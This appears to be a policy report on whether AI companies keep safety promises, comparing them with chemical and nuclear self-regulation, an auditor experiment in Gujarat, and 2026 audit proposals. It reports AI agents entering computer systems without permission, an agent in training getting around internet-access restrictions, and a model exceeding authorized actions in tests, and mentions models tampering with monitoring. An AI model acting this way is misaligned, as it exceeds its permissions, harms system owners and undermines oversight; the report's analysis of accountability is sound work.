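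The promise was less precise than it looked. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", so the amount wouldn't grow as the company acquired more. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023, which would make the team's share 20 units. If the company's total doubled every year, those 20 units would be 10% of it after one year and only 2.5% after three. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would have all 20 units throughout the four years or a smaller amount each year that added up to 20. The four years don't end until July 2027, so the company could still claim that it has time.

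Most people who read the announcement probably imagined a fifth of OpenAI's effort going into safety. If Fortune's sources were right, the team didn't get even the modest version of the promise. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much it spent, so outsiders have to rely on the accounts of former staff, and the claim remains a well-supported allegation. Anthropic's retreat, by contrast, is certain because the company made it in a public document.

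### The pauses of 2026

After these retreats, two of the same companies stopped some of their work because their models had caused security incidents during the summer of 2026. In these incidents, AI agents got into computer systems they had no permission to enter. Stopping the work delayed the companies and probably cost them money.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 (announced) | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. |
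| August 31 (announced) | Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and for several weeks the riskier environments in which it trains models |
| By September 25 | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models |
| September 28 (reported) | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The September pause followed another incident, in which an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal made the shelved release public, reporting that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

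OpenAI also took a step that looks like a safety framework working as intended. In early August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level in its framework, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It later confirmed the critical rating for hacking ability and began releasing the model in September with restrictions on that ability. The rating changed what the company did, though critics can object that OpenAI wrote the framework and judged its own safeguards.

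These events came too late to affect the grades in the index, which used evidence only up to June, but they complicate its account of the companies' promises. OpenAI had said it would support a general pause only if others joined, but it then stopped some of its own work alone. Anthropic paused part of its training six months after withdrawing its promise to pause. Both companies did more than an observer would probably have expected from their written policies.

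### Sincerity or damage control

As a costly signal, a pause should be better evidence of a company's motives than a pledge, unless a purely self-interested company would also have paused. Such a company would have had good reasons to stop after its agents broke into other people's systems. Two weeks of lost training might well cost less than the lawsuits, new laws and loss of business customers that another incident could bring.

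The distrusting observer in the earlier worked example thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is sincere. Suppose she believes that after a serious incident a sincere company would pause 95% of the time and an insincere one 70% of the time. These numbers are again illustrative. If the company does pause, that should raise her estimate from 20% to about 25%.

The shelved release seems more informative, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before the model reached the public. If she thinks a sincere company would hold the model back 80% of the time and an insincere one 30%, her estimate should rise from 20% to 40%. She might reasonably choose numbers closer together, because an insincere company would also have had reasons to hold the model back. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by late September, a model that exceeds its permissions is a poor product as well as a dangerous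 one, and the company already had another flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on sale.

In each of these cases, the company stopped only after the first incidents. That counts somewhat against the companies, since their frameworks were supposed to catch dangers in advance. But the incidents are better evidence about the companies' ability than about their intentions. Stopping afterward doesn't show that they were insincere, because a well-meaning company also learns from its accidents.

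A company acting out of concern for safety should keep its stricter controls after the news coverage has faded, and should be willing to stop again even if a competitor is about to overtake it. A company limiting the damage from a scandal would relax those controls once the pressure was off. Short pauses in the middle of a scandal are consistent with either motive.

### How trustworthy the companies have been

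AI companies have been fairly reliable about promises that were easy to keep or suited their business. All 16 White House signatories described what their models could do, which also served as advertising, and most of the largest developers published a safety framework by the Seoul deadline. Companies have been much less reliable about promises to give something up, such as computing power or the freedom to keep developing models when a competitor does. This pattern, which the theory of cheap talk predicts, means that a company's good record on publishing reports is weak evidence that it would hold back a profitable model.

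The differences between companies are also large. OpenAI and Anthropic came near the top of both assessments, which used different methods and evidence from different years. Both assessments reward companies that publish a lot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the results are a reason to trust a promise from Anthropic or OpenAI more than one from Mistral or xAI.

The public does not seem to make these distinctions. Young adults in the CNBC survey distrusted Anthropic's chief executive more than the heads of OpenAI and Meta, even though Anthropic had the highest grade in the index published a month earlier. Their distrust may be justified, but it is unlikely to be based on the companies' record on their commitments, because few people are likely to have read a study with 480 scores or compared two versions of a safety policy.

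It is also hard to say what people would think if they did know the record. People who assumed that AI companies ignore their promises altogether might be pleasantly surprised by an average of 53%, or by a company that stopped its own training, while those who took the pledges to pause at face value would probably trust the companies less. Polls could test this by telling some respondents what a company promised and what it then did.

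## Evidence from self-regulation and auditing in other industries

Decades before AI companies made safety pledges, disasters frightened the public and led the American nuclear and chemical industries to start regulating themselves. Economists have since measured some of the results in the chemical industry. A later experiment with factories in India tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its own auditor.

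### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls also found that people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company therefore couldn't do much for its reputation by itself.

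The American chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the 1980s with Responsible Care, which every member had to join. This was typical, according to Nash, who writes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop record that the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care by 2000.

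The American version had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The codes required procedures rather than specific results. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste, but they decided by how much. King and Lenox point out that a program to save office paper could have qualified. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had.

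### Whether members polluted less

American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not they belong to Responsible Care. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities until 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

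The companies that joined were dirtier than comparable companies that didn't, and they then improved more slowly. Because the industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction while non-members were doing better. The trade association's current figures have the same problem. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports that members have had 24% fewer of the most serious process safety events since 2017, but it doesn't report how non-members did.

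King and Lenox were more confident that the program hadn't helped than that it had done harm. A stricter analysis of whether companies changed after joining or leaving found no clear effect of membership, but few companies joined or left, so it relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

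Another difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, they might look worse than non-members even if the program was helping them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this by using reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant whose pollution was being measured. For example, local pressure to clean up a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join. That pressure shouldn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes, membership is the likely cause.

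This method can bias the study's estimates in either direction. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, the program would look better than it was, and if Dow moved its dirtier production to Louisiana, the program would look worse. An early draft of the study found that membership did not reduce plants' pollution relative to their size, and in some versions of the analysis increased their toxic air pollution by 7–9%. In the final version, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, the economists estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the industry were cutting this pollution by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to roughly four years of typical reductions.

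King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership worked as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member could say that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders who couldn't tell members apart had less reason to press any one of them. Their data fit this explanation, because after the program began, non-members improved faster than before and members did not. Similarly, an AI company with a published safety framework might face fewer questions than one without, and become less careful.

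### The better record on accidents

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. A second method gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the benefit could be modest.

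The benefit may not have lasted either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used a similar method on the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no clear reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the program mainly helped at the beginning, or that other companies caught up.

The results for pollution and accidents may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. AI companies have likewise been most reliable about promises that suited their business, so a company might keep a promise to stop its models from breaking into its own servers more faithfully than a promise to study the models' effects on society.

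### Adding an outside check

In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested whether members were as open as the program required. It telephoned 192 facilities with nine questions about their policies. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and only 17% of those (about 19 facilities) answered every question. In 1996, the association introduced a voluntary review in which people from other chemical companies examined a member's management systems. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to provide the required information.

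The association announced a larger reform in 2002. When The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, an industry representative replied that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that members were now required to have their security verified by outsiders. From 2005, every member also had to have an independent, accredited auditing firm certify its management system, and to renew the certificate every three years.

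This certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data from 821 plants to compare members and non-members before and after the change, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Neither result rules out a small benefit, but the studies would probably have detected a large one.

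The most likely explanation is that certification did not require a company to reach any particular level of emissions. In a 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain that a company only had to show that it had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, and that it was making progress. A company could pass by being well organized, which is close to Power's complaint about audits that examine an organization's controls instead of its work.

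Timing may also have mattered. According to the same draft, laws covered only 13% of the program's activities in 1988 but 75% by 2002, so certification had less to add.

Other evidence is more favorable to outside checks. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also requires an outside audit of a company's systems rather than its emissions. The two most systematic studies that Vidovic and colleagues reviewed found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care's certification was closely modeled on this standard, so the design of the audit can't easily explain the different results. Perhaps the companies that chose to get an ISO audit were more serious about pollution, while Responsible Care required every member to get one.

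King has since argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs have both impartial checks and some outside force that disciplines members, such as campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care had impartial checks from 2005, but members that did badly still had little to fear from the association. This suggests that an audit of AI companies' commitments is worth much less if it covers only procedures and a bad result has no consequences.

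### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. While the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered stricter rules, the industry began to regulate matters such as operator training itself, according to a National Academies report. It did this mainly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the companies that ran the reactors set up and funded. INPO sends teams of experts, including staff from other nuclear companies, to inspect each plant and report on it confidentially.

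The standard account of self-regulation in the nuclear power industry is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees (1994). Rees describes an extraordinary change in safety standards after the Three Mile Island accident and calls the success of self-regulation surprising. The title refers to the companies' shared fate: people who had seen one reactor fail were afraid of all of them, so another accident anywhere could have led the government to close plants whose operators had done nothing wrong.

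But shared fate doesn't guarantee cooperation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when the whole industry suffers from a failure, each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others. Chemical companies also shared a reputation after Bhopal, and many of them seem to have left the effort to others. Nuclear companies had several other reasons to take the inspections seriously.

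A badly run nuclear plant is an embarrassment to its competitors, and insurance makes it a financial risk to them too. Under US federal law, if an accident at one reactor does more damage to the public than its own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. The companies also insure their plants through a jointly owned mutual insurer, and a plant with a poor rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, can expect to pay more.

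The companies were in a good position to act on this. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, note that they were fewer than the chemical companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. A company was unlikely to lose customers by spending money on safety or sharing a good method with another.

They also had a regulator behind them, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC, unlike INPO, could close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO hardly ever made such referrals, but the threat of one could still make its ordinary inspections effective because every plant manager knew about it.

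It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry adopts a program at the same time, there is no comparison group. Nuclear operators had also just learned a lot from a frightening accident, and might have become more careful even without inspections. The case for INPO therefore rests more on how well its methods fit the problem, and on Rees's detailed history, than on a measured effect.

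The other reservation about INPO is its secrecy. In 1993, the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's confidential reports with what the NRC had published. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group concluded that INPO had found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public. To INPO's credit, its inspectors were evidently finding problems, and confidentiality may have encouraged plant staff to be candid with them. But people living near a plant could not tell whether its owner had fixed the problems, and if the NRC wasn't following them up, the threat of regulatory action behind INPO's inspections was weaker than it looked.

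### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

INPO's inspectors worked for the industry as a whole. Much more often, the company being inspected hires the inspector, as AI companies generally do. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how this affects audit results in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The experiment provides unusually good evidence about auditors, but it doesn't show whether companies keep voluntary promises, because the audits were compulsory, unlike Responsible Care.

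Since 1996, a court had required Gujarat's more polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions and reported the results to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

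The regulators, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably reported measurements they had not taken.

With the regulator's help, the economists randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the rest under the existing one.

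| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees (roughly $900) |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of them |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |

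Because auditors were assigned at random, a plant could not choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. The fixed fee covered the cost of the work plus a small margin and didn't depend on the findings. Staff from the engineering colleges did the repeat checks, arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

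Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needed the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business, however often someone repeated the readings. Without repeat readings, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe. And if the fee hadn't covered the cost of sampling, even an auditor with no ties to the plant might have made up the numbers.

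### What honest auditors changed

Under the ordinary system, 29% of the audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract suspicion than much lower readings. Under the new system, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported more truthfully at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had hired them. This is good evidence that the auditors knew how to do the job and that the arrangement, rather than the character of particular auditors, caused the false reports.

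A rough calculation suggests that the new system would make a clean report more credible. Suppose that 50 of every 100 readings really met the standard and that auditors always reported those correctly. Under the ordinary system, another 29 would falsely appear to meet it, so only 50 of the 79 clean readings, or 63%, would be true. Under the new system, only 6 would falsely appear to meet it, so 50 of 56, or 89%, would be true. The 50 is an assumption, but similar numbers would lead to the same conclusion. A company that had really met the standard would gain from the stricter system, because people would have more reason to believe its results.

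About six months after the last audits, a separate survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit and could have a plant's electricity cut off. If nobody had been able to act on the reports, better auditing might have improved them without reducing pollution much.

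The experiment tested all the parts of the new system together, so it can't show which had the most effect. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also raised the money for the study's central fund themselves, so a permanent system would need another source. A compulsory levy on the plants could provide the money without letting any plant choose its auditor. On this view, companies can pay for their own inspections as long as they don't control who gets the money.

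About 30% of the plants in both groups filed no audit report in a given year, even though the penalty could be closure. Some were exempt or had shut down, but others risked the penalty. Reforming the auditors did not address the plants that avoided audits.

### Whether the public trusted the companies again

Responsible Care's founders wanted to improve the companies' safety so that the public would think better of them. The researchers who evaluated the program measured emissions and accidents but not public opinion, and the polls that King and Lenox cite stop in 1990, when the program had barely begun. One discouraging sign is that, according to Vidovic and colleagues' draft, outside supporters had lost interest by 2002 and some companies had begun to distance themselves from the program.

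INPO's reports were confidential, so they could hardly have reassured the public directly, although having fewer accidents may have made the industry more trusted over time. In Gujarat, the audits went to the regulator and the plant, and the experiment did not measure local people's opinions. These cases therefore provide evidence about how to make companies more trustworthy, but not about how to win back the public's trust.

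King and Lenox explain why public trust in an industry can rise without its conduct improving, even when the whole industry is trying to regulate itself. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish, which disappear if they cheat. Chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation, and their trade association could do that by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. If Responsible Care had restored the industry's reputation in the 1990s, the pollution studies suggest that at least some of that trust would have been misplaced. AI companies face the same temptation to change opinion instead of conduct if the purpose of a joint commitment is to calm the public.

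### How far the comparison with AI holds

The chemical studies and the Gujarat experiment depended on an agreed measure of harm. A pound of arsenic is the same whichever company emits it, and a second inspector can resample the same chimney. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is probably one of those industries for now, because there is no agreed unit for measuring the danger that a model might help someone build a weapon.

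Some of the Gujarat method could still work. A second team could repeat a random 20% of an auditor's tests on the same model and compare the results. This would expose invented or softened findings, but not tests that were too weak to find anything, because both teams would get the same reassuring answer.

Twenty AI companies signed up to the Seoul commitments, few enough for each to watch the others, as nuclear operators could. But having so few companies would also make it difficult to prove that a joint safety program worked. King and Lenox had thousands of chemical facilities to compare, whereas a researcher studying AI would have only 20 companies, many of which joined on the same day.

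The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. Responsible Care's certificates last three years, and an AI company may release several generations of models in that time. A nuclear inspector can also draw on years of experience with similar reactors, while an AI auditor may be testing for an ability that no earlier model had. Annual visits would suit the parts of a company that change slowly, such as how it protects its model weights or who has the authority to stop a release. The models themselves would have to be checked much more often.

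AI companies seem to share a reputation. Most Americans can't tell them apart, so an accident at one would probably make people more suspicious of all of them and increase support for laws that bind them all. But they also compete directly. A chatbot user worried by a scandal can switch to a rival within minutes, whereas a nuclear operator couldn't easily take over the customers of another operator's plant that had to close. An AI company may therefore expect to gain from a competitor's accident, at least if it is small, and this gives it less reason to help prevent one.

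Insurance could strengthen those reasons. If AI companies had to contribute to the cost of each other's accidents, as reactor owners do, each would want to know how careful the others were and would have grounds to demand an inspection. Inspections by a rival's engineers might reveal more than a company would like, so inspectors working for the insurer could be more acceptable. Membership would still have to be compulsory, as it is by law for reactor owners, because a voluntary pool would mostly attract companies that expected to need the money, much as Responsible Care attracted the dirtier chemical companies.

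## Audits and penalties attached to AI companies' promises

In both the nuclear industry and Gujarat, a regulator could act on what the inspectors found. The AI companies' latest joint promise also includes an outside auditor, but gives nobody the power to penalize a company that breaks the promise. Older laws against deception and some newer AI laws could provide part of that penalty.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

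On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use. The monitoring covers areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and the company ensures that its models don't get into computer systems in unintended ways.
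2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

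The rule about computer systems came from recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord goes further than the White House commitments of 2023 by requiring outsiders to check a company's safeguards as well as its models, and directors to act on the results. But the 2023 signatories promised to publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish those findings or specifies a finding that would stop a release.

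An auditor can confirm that a safeguard works "as intended" without judging whether it is adequate. Suppose a company's monitoring software reads 5% of what its AI agents do and flags everything suspicious in that 5%. If the company intended to read only 5%, an auditor could truthfully say the software is working as intended. The accord doesn't clearly require the auditor to judge whether 5% is enough.

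The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, turning the four steps into law may make sense over time, but the companies are committed to them either way.

### The dates set in December

Officials met representatives of the signatories on December 3, and the White House announced some deadlines, which Reuters reported. The companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting their internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

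The wording on the board review is softer than the rest, so a company whose committee hadn't met by the end of January could say that it had tried. But the other dates improve on the accord, which set none. As with the Seoul commitments, a deadline makes a broken promise easier to catch, at least if the promised action is public. If a company hired an auditor without naming it, people couldn't tell whether it had met the December date in any useful sense.

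The auditor has to be in place a month before the minimum standards do, which is a little odd. It could help write the standards during that month, but it would then be assessing controls it had helped to design.

### The case for the accord

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a significant positive step in a statement that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. He argued that the leaders of every major American AI lab had now committed to several layers of audits and reviews, and that this should make people more confident in the technology. The accord also appeals to trust and presents internal controls as the first step.

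The administration's case rests more on the burden of regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves. According to Baker Botts, Trump and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also say they will strictly enforce existing laws against bad conduct. On this view, a new AI statute would slow the industry and add little, because the government can already punish companies that do harm.

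There are better arguments for the accord than the ones its supporters usually make. The first deadline came about three months after the signing, which is probably faster than Congress would have managed. Because six competitors signed together, a careful company doesn't have to bear the cost of an audit alone. The board committee may matter most, because once an auditor has told directors in writing about a serious problem, they can't easily claim later that they didn't know. Under American company law, shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings.

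The accord's effect on what companies do is harder to judge. When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But more than two weeks before the accord existed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised to bring in outside evaluators.

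Even a successful accord might not satisfy the public, since likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll strongly preferred required review to voluntary review.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Critics of the accord have focused on the third layer. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, observes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two companies could both keep the promise even if one got a far more rigorous assessment than the other.

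Desai's examples show how this could happen without anyone lying. A firm might audit controls that it helped a company design. An evaluator might accept a narrow assignment and write a favorable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Or an evaluator might find a serious weakness, and the company might then pressure it to narrow the scope. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, outside review of the assessors' own work, and reports that state clearly what the assessor left out.

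Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from rules of this kind. That is a reason to be wary of her remedies, especially accreditation, which can keep out competent competitors as well as incompetent ones. But it gives little reason to doubt the gap itself, because anyone can read the third layer and see that it leaves "independent" undefined.

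The signatories could fill the gap themselves, since they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. Competitors can probably agree on what an auditor's report should contain without much legal risk. An agreement to delay every release until an audit is complete would benefit the public more, but it would also be more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

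### What a more demanding audit would involve

The most detailed proposal for filling the gap is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published eight months before the accord. Under their proposal, auditors would check a company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

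Proponents of company-wide audits argue that an accurate finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might correctly report that a company's public chatbot is well controlled, while an internal version of the same model has more permissions and fewer safeguards. A company might protect its public service carefully but store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. A small change after the audit, such as giving the model a new tool, can also make the findings outdated within days.

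The table sets out the proposal's four levels of assurance. The costs are Brundage and colleagues' own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Gaps between the documents and what staff really do | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Records of training, computing power and safety decisions, with staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
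| 3 | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, it might report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. A citizen could learn much more from the second statement.

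The proposal's independence rules are stricter than anything in the accord. Lead auditors could not own shares directly in the company they audit. Auditing firms would keep their audits separate from consulting, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. If a company withheld information without good reason, the auditor would count that against it. A new public body would set standards for the auditors and could take away their accreditation, much as the United States created a board to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

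The hardest part is deciding how to pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on its findings, but they concede that an auditor might still go easy on a company to get hired again. The Gujarat experiment showed that auditors can become much more truthful when companies no longer choose and pay them. The proposal calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and at the third level someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

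Another common safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, often to 10% or 15%. This would be hard for specialists in frontier AI to meet, because few companies build frontier models. A firm that earned all its income from auditing the accord's six signatories, in equal shares, would get about 17% from each, so it would need other clients to meet either limit.

### How the accord compares

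The accord doesn't specify which of these audit levels a company should buy, but its wording implies at least the second. It calls for checking whether controls are "operating as intended", and a first-level audit can't reliably establish whether staff follow the documents.

A second-level audit takes months, so an auditor hired on December 31 could give a board committee meeting on January 31 little more than a work plan and some early impressions. The January review could still be useful if the directors used it to decide what the auditor may see. But if the company announced in February that its board had found it in compliance, the announcement would be based mostly on the company's own account.

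Cost can't explain a decision to choose the lowest level, because even several million dollars a year is very little to companies of this size. Better excuses are that deep access could expose trade secrets and that few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to become practical by the middle of 2026, but only with investment in protecting companies' information and standardizing methods.

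### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Before the accord, two of its signatories had promised something closer to the higher levels. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Unlike outsiders who test a finished model, evaluators inside a company can follow a model through its training and ask its developers why they made a decision.

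Anthropic's first choice was controversial. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture would fail that test, and it would also have trouble meeting the separation between audits and consulting in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Accenture may still do honest work, but people who distrust Anthropic have an obvious reason not to believe its findings.

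METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, is a more convincing choice. By mid-October, six of its researchers had Anthropic laptops, office space and access roughly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic gave up the right to block. Anthropic can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the reasons.

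Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers with different terms. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when the arrangement began. Reviews reported in headlines as the work of outside experts could therefore differ greatly in how much freedom those experts had.

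The right to publish is the most valuable part of METR's agreement. If a company can suppress bad reports, the public learns less from a good one, because people can't know how many bad ones the company is hiding. Under METR's terms, people could notice if no report was published.

The team has only six people, which is a weakness. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls the access exactly what people have been asking for. Both could be right, since six people with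 good access may find real problems in the areas they cover and miss those elsewhere.

### An early test of the right to publish

METR published reports on Anthropic on November 5, one based on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

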